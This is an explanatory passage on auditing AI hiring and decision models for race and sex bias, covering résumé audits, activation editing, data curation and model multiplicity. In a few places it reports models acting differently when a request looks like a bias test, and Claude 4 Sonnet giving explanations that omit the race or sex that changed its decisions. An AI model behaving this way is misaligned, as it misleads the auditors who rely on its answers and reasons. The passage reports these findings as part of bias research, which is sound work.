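A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Pairing makes the test precise because differences between résumés cancel out. If the model accepted about half of all candidates, an auditor using unrelated résumés for the two groups would need roughly nine times as many résumés for the same margin of error.

The 2.12 points measure the effect of the name, not of proxies such as the work-history gaps in the dispatcher example. A name may also suggest things besides race, such as income or citizenship.

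In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in how they described the candidate. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". On average, the male versions got salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher than the female versions, depending on the model and the recruiter role the prompt assigned to it.

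For 300 of the résumés, the researchers also paired male names with the female descriptions and female names with the male ones, to separate the two kinds of signal. The table gives results for four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average salary estimate for the female versions.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
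| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

An auditor who swapped only the names would have cleared GPT-4o-mini. Swapping everything would have shown a gap in all four models, but not its cause. When the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training, the descriptions still had a significant effect in every model, but the name, title and pronouns had one only in Llama. However, the descriptions were based on stereotypes, and real women and men may not describe themselves that way.

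Models can also miss the group a résumé is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models which group each of 504 résumés suggested. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for the White versions, for which they mostly answered that they could not tell. A test meant to compare Black and White applicants may therefore be comparing applicants whose race is apparent to the model with applicants whose race is not.

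### Adding the company to the prompt

Earlier experiments had suggested that simply telling a model to ignore race and sex would remedy bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked in prompts closer to those an employer might write. They used real information technology résumés, varied the names, and included one of four anti-bias instructions in every prompt. Then they added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page.

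With the bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. Adding the company details widened Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 points to 11, in favor of Black candidates. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer removed those gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever gaps appeared, they favored Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases from Meta's careers page that praise diversity, so those phrases don't seem to explain the direction.

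Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés flipped with the applicant's apparent race or sex, but none of its written explanations mentioned either one. Removing names would not have been enough to prevent bias, because models shown résumés without names still favored members of alumni groups from the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College over members of groups from Georgetown and Emory.

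Karvonen and Marks also tried a remedy inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gave them a direction u that carries information about race. They then replaced every activation v with

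v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 on this measure and the other −1, every activation scores 1 after the edit, whoever the applicant is. They made the same edit for sex.

The edit brought gaps below 2.5 points in every setting the researchers tested, and usually below 1 point. It also worked for the college signal, although the directions came from a separate set of artificial texts. It lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The evidence for the edit is better than the evidence for the instructions, because the edit still worked when the prompt changed. But the edit doesn't address age or disability, and the researchers tested it only on models anyone can download. An employer also needs access to the model's internals to make the edit, which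 customers of commercial models normally lack.

### Why audits of similar models disagree

One reason is the model's generation. Gao and colleagues found that of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant racial gap. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favored women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. The researchers suspect that developers' training against bias first overcorrected and then improved. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 is the only earlier model in their comparison.

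Whether an audit finds bias against men or against women can also depend on which decision it tests. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but they recommended paying her less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar a man would get.

The wording of the job advertisement also affects the bias that an audit measures. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that assertive, "agentic" language in a posting lowered female candidates' scores. The effect was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison goes the same way. Language that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered non-White candidates' scores by 0.65 to 0.76 on the same scale. These tests explicitly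 stated each candidate's group, and removing that label showed that it caused most of the effect. The figures therefore may not apply to résumés that contain only a name. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which reviews earlier audits, suggests that the task's framing and the gendered language of job descriptions may determine which sex a model favors.

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave the same 14 models requests for charitable aid in different question formats, under names that signaled race and sex. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White ones, and there was no clear effect for Black claimants. When the models divided $10,000 among several claimants, nearly all split it equally if the requests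 differed only in the names, but the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121 if the requests also told different stories. Lukk concludes that matched requests shown together understate the disparities, perhaps because models respond differently to what looks like a bias test.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the names attached to each application. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants, about half Lukk's figure.

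They also tested Lukk's explanation for the equal splits. Their models tied all the candidates when the applications differed only in race, but also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so a tie may mean only that the applications were otherwise identical. The models described both kinds of request as fairness tests 89% of the time, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of identical content from the effect of an obvious test.

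A null result is more informative when the auditor can show that the test would have found a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran planted known disparities in the triage rankings and measured one of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the margin of error for the smaller one included zero. In hiring, they had enough data to rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places, which is less than the 0.067-place gap Lukk found for Asian claimants. In lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 places, so a gap of the size Lukk reported could still exist there.

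The same experiment produced two effects that an auditor could mistake for bias. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any the researchers found for race, or larger. Black applicants also seemed to lose 0.32 points when the researchers reworded the prompt, but the Black and White names in that part of the test had appeared on different applications. With the same applications for both groups, the effect of the rewording was −0.01.

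### Models that pass the direct test

An auditor can also ask a model directly about stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 questions about stereotypes that gave too little information to justify an answer. GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that there was not enough information.

Their indirect test gave a different result. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. The model gets a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group labels beside each. The score is the share of good words given the label the stereotype predicts, plus the corresponding share of bad words, minus 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means complete agreement with the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight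 pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

In another test of the models, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then chose which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job. Across models, the biases in such decisions were weaker than those in the word test.

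In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) later repeated the word test on other models, using 15 of the stereotypes. They ran it with and without a setting or instruction that makes the model reason before answering.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
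| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The original finding held in all four model families when the models answered without reasoning. Reasoning sharply reduced the scores in two families, although the OpenAI comparison uses two different models. Reasoning had no significant effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotation of the word "cause". Apsel and Jones think reasoning may lead models to apply the values their developers trained into them, but they caution that a lower score might reflect only better performance on this test.

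Training against bias may widen the difference between the results of direct and indirect tests. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that such training suppressed stereotypes in direct answers but had limited effect on indirect ones. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that it strengthens indirect bias by making models less likely to represent race.

It is less clear what the word test predicts about hiring. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that ChatGPT-4o scored an average of 0.45 on a medical version of the test, in the direction of the stereotypes. Yet in the experiments with company details, GPT-4o favored Black candidates. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. In Bai and colleagues' decision test, one of the two candidates has to get the lower-status job, whereas a screening tool that evaluates applicants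 one at a time can select both for interviews. An indirect test can show that a model has absorbed a stereotype, but auditors have to test interview decisions directly to find out which applicants the model will select.

### Queries, computing power and access

Auditors often ask companies for access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much that access improves an audit compared with more data or computing power. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data to have demographic parity gaps of different sizes, then trained another program to act as the auditor and estimate each gap. The auditor was allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate, had between 500 and 200,000 parameters, and could see either the classifier's decisions alone or progressively more of its internal calculations.

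Among auditing programs with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger program reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, probably because a parity gap is the difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. This explanation should also apply to language models, but the exact figures may not, because these classifiers had just five inputs.

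Access mattered much more in a second experiment, in which the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different case. When the auditing program saw only the yes-or-no decisions, it detected the substitutions no better than chance, no matter how many queries it had. It improved when it could also see the model's raw score and internal calculations. In *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?*, Hansen (2023) questions whether any audit without internal access is valid in high-stakes settings where interests conflict. The cheating experiment supports that concern, but when the answers are genuine, an auditor who wants only the parity gap would do better to ask for more queries.

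Choosing queries well can also reduce the number an auditor needs. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing language models in rounds. After each batch of answers, the method trains two small stand-in models that roughly match the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two. The method then queries the cases on which the stand-ins' answers differ most, which narrows the range fastest.

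They measured the gap in AUC, the ranking measure described earlier, and aimed for an average error below 0.02. On a model trained to detect hateful comments, with a large bias planted in it, their method needed 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for a random sample balanced by group. When GPT-4.1-mini matched biographies to occupations, the method needed 340 queries and the random sample 1,748. At a looser target of 0.05, the difference on biographies was small (148 queries against 212), and for roughly the first hundred queries the method did worse than random sampling. It also needs considerable computing power, and the correct answer and group for every case.

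Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the range between the two stand-ins as a guarantee. On the biographies, the small stand-ins imitated GPT-4.1-mini poorly, so the true gap fell outside the range more often than it did on the comments. Even an accurate range applies only to the measure, the cases and the time of the audit, and a system that stays within it can still do serious harm.

When a matched-pair test finds no gap, that result also holds only under the conditions tested. A null result from a different test does not refute the 2.12-point gap measured in GPT-3.5 with a particular prompt and set of names. An auditor who tested Mistral Small 24B only with the bare prompt would have found a 2-point gap and missed the 11-point gap that appeared when the prompt described the company.

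## Experiments that change the training data

If an audit shows that a model treats groups differently, the developer can try to fix the problem by changing the training data and retraining the model. To find out when this works, researchers alter one aspect of the data, retrain the model and test it on cases they have not altered.

### Deleting the protected trait

Suppose the delivery company trains a model to imitate its past recruiters' decisions. The recruiters reviewed 1,000 equally qualified applicants, half of them White and half Black, and interviewed 70% of the White applicants and 40% of the Black ones. If the data include race, the model gives White applicants a score of 0.7 and Black applicants 0.4. If the company then interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, it interviews every White applicant and no Black ones.

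The company then deletes the race column. The files still contain home addresses, and the city has two postcodes.

| Postcode | White applicants | Black applicants | Interviewed by the recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 64% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 46% |

The retrained model scores North applicants at 0.64, which is (400 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.4)/500, and South applicants at 0.46. The recruiters ignored postcodes, but interview rates differ between the two areas because more White applicants live in North. With these scores, everyone from North gets an interview and no one from South does, so 80% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants are interviewed. Deleting race cut the gap from 100 points to 60, which is still twice the recruiters' gap of 30.

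Deleting stated race from the inputs guarantees the same score for two applicants who differ only in that field, so this model, like the dispatcher model, would pass a matched-pair test. The company could delete the postcode too, but other inputs may also reveal race, and each deletion can remove useful information.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a second model could guess the missing trait from the remaining inputs, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data and 0.93 for sex in a census dataset on income. It was 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays, where the information is in the image itself and can't be removed by deleting a column.

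An average like this can miss an input that reveals the trait for only a few people. Suppose 10 of the 500 Black applicants list membership in a Black professional association and no White applicant does. Guessing everyone's race from that input alone would be right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, yet the input identifies those ten people with certainty. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) therefore proposes judging an input by its most revealing value. The Bayes factor measures how revealing a value is by dividing the odds of belonging to the group among people with that value by the odds among everyone. The odds of being Black are 400 to 100 in South and even overall, so the factor is 4.

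Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, uses the same cut-off for the Bayes factor whatever the group's size. If a lender instead flagged only values that made group membership 95% likely, the required factor would be 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%. Proxies for small groups would be much harder to flag. The test examines one input at a time, so it can miss a postcode and an occupation that reveal race only in combination.

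Dropping a proxy can also make predictions more accurate. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers models that courts use to estimate the risk of future crime. Developers train these models on arrests, because nobody has a full record of crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests and behavior differs little between neighborhoods, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because crimes there are more likely to lead to arrest. But a model that uses neighborhood as an input will assign that person a higher risk, because they are more likely to be arrested again.

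Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a developer should leave out an input if its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs when the other inputs are held fixed. A developer can calculate the first correlation but usually has to make an assumption about the second. Even in their own test on 25,918 real felony cases, the researchers had to simulate the true outcome, future crimes.

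### Balancing the groups

If a company has files on 380 men and 20 women, a model trained on them may learn what predicts success for men and guess badly about women. Adding women to the data should help, but how much it helps depends on why the model makes more mistakes about them. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts:

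- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available inputs.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that remains because the type of model cannot fit the best rule, however many samples it is trained on.
- Variance is the error that comes from having one particular training sample instead of another.

The gap between two groups is then the sum of three differences:

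gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

Here is an invented example, in percentage points.

| Source of error | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Bias | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Variance | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 9 |

If variance falls in proportion to the number of cases, training on four times as many women would reduce their variance from 8 points to 2 and the gap from 9 to 3. More data of the same kind would not remove the 2 points that come from noise. To reduce those, the company needs new inputs, such as the reason for a gap in someone's work history, and to reduce the 1 point from bias, it needs a more flexible model. Chen and colleagues also proved that when noise differs between groups, a developer without new information can equalize the error rates only by adding bias or variance to the error of the best possible rule.

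They tried this analysis on census records of 32,561 people, with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced the gap between women's and men's false negative rates by 40%. By their estimate, unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, perhaps because the inputs explained less of the variation in women's pay. With book reviews, by contrast, their results suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate the gap.

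Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of balancing by doing the opposite, removing some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data in seven datasets. They then measured the gap in false negative rates on test sets that still included everyone. This gave eight comparisons, because they tested one dataset for both sex and marital status. Removing 80% of the group never changed the average gap by more than 3 points, which suggests that restoring those people would not have changed the gap much either. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in two comparisons and narrowed it in one.

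Wrong labels had a much larger effect. (A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.) The researchers changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones, as a prejudiced manager might. In the census data, the gap between the sexes rose from 8 points to 21. With these labels, the average gap was larger in six of the eight comparisons when the training data included the disadvantaged group than when it left the group out. Most of these differences were within the normal variation between training runs, but for marital status the gap was 13 points larger. Adding more people from a group can therefore widen the gap if their labels are unfair.

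Another way to balance data is to keep every record but give some more weight than others. A common formula for a record's weight multiplies its group's share of the data by its outcome's share, then divides by the share of records that have both. After reweighting, every group appears to have the same rate of the outcome. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested this formula in simulations where all the labels were correct. In one setting, a group that made up 20% of patients had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. The overall rate is 10.7%, so each sick member of the smaller group gets a weight of 10.7/13.5, or 0.79, and the model learns to underestimate that group's risk.

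Across 3,000 simulated datasets, reweighting narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group. That group's false negative rate rose by 6 points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would have considered the reweighting a success. Ionescu and colleagues note that if doctors had underdiagnosed the smaller group, its recorded rate might be too low, and reweighting could partly correct the error.

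Balancing works better when the problem is a misleading correlation in the data and the labels are right. In a standard test with pictures of birds, most water birds appear against water, so a model can learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that retraining just the final layer of such a model gave significant gains only when the new data was better balanced across groups than the original training data.

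### Changing what the model predicts

The best evidence for curation comes from an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a program offering dedicated nurses and additional appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied its use at a large academic hospital, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients whose risk scores were in the top 3% for the program and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

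The algorithm used insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but the developer had excluded race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, and the scores were well calibrated to that cost. Among patients in the top 5%, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The researchers then linked the scores to medical records. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same scores. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, so a score that predicted cost accurately underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White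 patients. Possible reasons for the lower cost include difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and different treatment by doctors.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of changing the label. They trained three new models in the same way, without using race, and compared the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
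|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model trained to predict illness was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the program's purpose.

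The researchers also used a simulation to estimate the original disparity. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model achieved that figure, which depends on knowing how many conditions patients turned out to have.

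The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

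New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which owned the product, demanding that it show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost accurately, but doing so had caused the bias.

The fix worked because the researchers could compare the costs with a second record of each patient's health, including laboratory results. The new label may have faults too, because a count of chronic conditions can miss undiagnosed illness in people who get less care. The delivery company would have a harder time, because it has only the managers' ratings. If it suspects that one manager marked women down, it needs another measure of their work, such as late deliveries, to tell which ratings to change.

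### Filtering text for large models

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could label by hand, so developers use programs to filter it. Removing racist or sexist pages should leave a model with fewer stereotypes to learn. But ordinary pages also contain stereotypes, for example when most of the nurses they mention are women. A filter may also remove useful text.

Recent experiments suggest that filtering training data helps less than one might expect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on a large pool of web text with models trained on versions filtered to remove low-quality text, which kept between 2% and 50% of the pool. Any advantage of the filtered text disappeared during training, and disappeared earlier in larger models.

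*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how often models choose harmful actions. Adding synthetic text that portrays AI positively produced most of the reduction in harmful choices. Filtering out existing text about AI as well brought only marginal gains in most settings, and none when the developers added the positive text in an extra round of training at the end. The paper concludes that these gains do not justify the complexity of filtering and the risk of losing useful data.

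Later training can partly undo the effects of filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller dataset, restored some of the ability that filtering had removed from models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. An employer that fine-tunes a filtered language model on its past hiring decisions might likewise reintroduce a bias. But none of these experiments measured bias against groups of people, so they are only indirect evidence about how filtering affects bias in hiring.

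### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filters look for harmful content, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that contains no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the experiment:

1. The researchers tell one copy of a language model, the "teacher", that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
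2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second copy, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student about its favorite animal.

In one version of the experiment, the share of the student model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, even though the numbers it was trained on contained no visible reference to wolves.

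The effect is fragile, however. It appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. It was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before the user's question. The 50.4% came from using the same system prompt in training and testing, and the figure fell to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the prompt for the test. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found a reliable effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

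The original explanation also requires the teacher and the student to start as the same model. If they do, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its internal settings toward the teacher's, which can give it the same preference. But *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which biases passed between different families of models through a dataset of concise answers. None of the defenses they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data.

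It is still uncertain whether a hiring bias can spread this way, since most experiments use harmless preferences such as favorite animals. The closest evidence comes from *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studied models that process both images and text. A teacher model's preferences, including some for facial features, passed to a student model through numerical labels for an unrelated task. The teacher and the student had started as the same model. A developer who trains on another model's output should therefore test the new model for the other model's known biases, even if the data look clean.

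### What inspecting the data can predict

Some properties of a dataset help predict which models will have large gaps. Ceccon and colleagues found that label errors do the most damage when the protected trait can be guessed from the other inputs, because the model can then learn to treat the disadvantaged group differently. When they made all of that group's favorable labels unfavorable, the gap reached 48 to 67 points in the four comparisons where the trait was easiest to guess (an AUC above 0.93). In the other four, it was between 9 and 28 points. A developer can calculate that AUC before training the real model.

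A small sample can also help a developer choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a measure of how easily a model can learn each group's labels to the health-care data. With only 1,024 records, 3% of the data available, the measure identified cost as a biased label and chronic conditions as the better choice. However, someone had to think of chronic conditions as an alternative and collect the data. The cost records alone would have looked accurate, because they were accurate records of cost.

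A system's decisions depend partly on choices the developer makes later, so even perfect knowledge of the training data would not be enough to predict them. In the postcode example, the data lead to scores of 0.64 for North and 0.46 for South. A threshold of 0.5 produces a 60-point gap between White and Black applicants. The gap disappears at a threshold of 0.45, where everyone gets an interview, and at 0.7, where nobody does.

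## Experiments that choose among equally accurate models

After settling on the training data, a developer still has choices to make, including the threshold and which of several equally accurate models to keep.

### Two models that are each right about 80 people

Suppose models A and B assess the same 100 applicants, and each is right about 80 of them.

| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
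| A is right | 70 | 10 |
| A is wrong | 10 | 10 |

The models disagree about 20 people, so whether those people get an interview depends on which model the company installs. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the number of these arbitrary decisions, which also depends on how many errors the models share. Two models that make 20 errors each and share s of them disagree about 2 × (20 − s) people, which ranges from 0 if they share every error to 40 if they share none.

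The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) links the idea's revival in machine learning to studies of "underspecification", including one by D'Amour and colleagues from 2022. A problem is underspecified when the data are not enough to single out one model, so models with the same test results can behave differently in use. Researchers have since begun to count the people for whom the decision they receive depends on which model the developer chose.

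### What a different random seed changes

A random seed is the number from which a training program generates its random choices, such as the model's starting settings and the order of the training cases. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network 50 times to predict income from American census records, changing only these random choices. They measured the gap between women and men as the average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates. This gap varied widely from run to run, while overall performance varied much less. Methods designed to reduce bias did not remove the variation.

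The researchers then changed one kind of randomness at a time. The gap varied much less when they fixed the order of the cases and changed only the starting settings, but it varied as much as before when they fixed the starting settings and changed only the order. The program adjusts the model after each small batch of cases, and the most recent batches strongly influence the gap. Groups with few members in the data are the most affected because the model's predictions about them are the least stable.

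The gap also kept changing from one pass through the data to the next within a single run, long after accuracy had stabilized. A developer who stops training one pass later can therefore get a different gap. To save compute, Ganesh and colleagues suggest recording the gap after each pass and using its variation to estimate how much it would vary across complete retrainings. They also found that a single pass through the data in a specially chosen order could narrow the gap with little effect on accuracy, though a dishonest developer could use the same method to widen it.

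Even a smaller change can affect individuals. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained models to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical images, using four network designs. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the models disagreed ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. An image counted if even one of the 50 models disagreed with the rest, so these shares would probably rise with more models.

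The test results did not clearly show which model was best. Accuracy on the ultrasounds differed by up to 16 points between models of the same design, but the test set had only 156 images. Models that did well on the validation set also often did worse on the test set. By a cautious statistical test, all but two of the 1,000 models were indistinguishable from the best one of their kind. A paired test, which compares two models image by image, detected more differences. For one design on abdominal CT scans, it found only 12% of the other models indistinguishable from the best on the test set. Some of the "equally valid" models were therefore probably worse, and a larger or better-designed test can rule them out.

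The more accurate models are, the less they can disagree, too. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger version of one network on retinal scans, average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 models agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and its diagnoses were hardly more consistent.

### Less disagreement than the worst case

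Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009 to help staff assess whether prisoners will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built possible replacements using records of about 17,500 releases. Each replacement is a scoring sheet that adds a whole number of points for each risk factor. They found 78 sheets with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups on the training data.

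The sheets gave very different weights to the same factors, yet two sheets picked at random agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of them. Most disagreements involved people with scores close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo also worked out how low the agreement could have been. It is lowest when the models' errors fall as evenly as possible across people. For a large set of models with error rate e, the chance that two of them agree about a person is then about

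1 − 2e(1 − e).

The search began from ordinary scoring sheets, which were wrong about 35.4% of the people released in 2019. At that error rate, agreement could have been as low as 54%.

Agreement was higher because the sheets tended to be wrong about the same people. If the 78 sheets had that same error rate, both sheets in a typical pair would have been wrong about the same 31 or so people in every 100, and each would have been wrong about another four or five whom the other got right. High agreement therefore makes the decisions less arbitrary but not more accurate.

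Studies of COMPAS and other standard datasets have often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may explain the difference. Besides being accurate, each sheet had to have small gaps between groups and never raise a person's score for progress in rehabilitation. The more a developer requires of a model, the fewer models there are to choose from. But the search did not list every possible sheet, and the ones it missed might have disagreed more.

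### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If equally accurate models select different people, some of the models may have smaller gaps between groups than others. A company could train many models and keep one with a small gap, and some legal scholars argue that it should have a duty to look for such a model.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examine the objection that a more equal model must be a worse one. They measure a model's usefulness to the company as

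U = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate

where λ is the weight the company gives to false positives. The dispatcher model from the first section interviewed 68 of the 91 suitable applicants and 17 of the 109 unsuitable ones. With λ = 1, its usefulness is 68/91 − 17/109, or 0.59.

A perfect model would interview the 41 suitable women and the 50 suitable men, giving it a usefulness of 1 and a gap of 9 points. The company could close that gap by also interviewing nine unsuitable women, which adds 9/109 to the false positive rate and lowers usefulness to 0.92. (Turning away nine suitable men instead would lower usefulness slightly more.) So for any model with a usefulness of 0.92 or less, some rule with no gap is at least as useful. Laufer and colleagues prove this in general, and closing the gap has to reduce usefulness only when a model is already extremely accurate.

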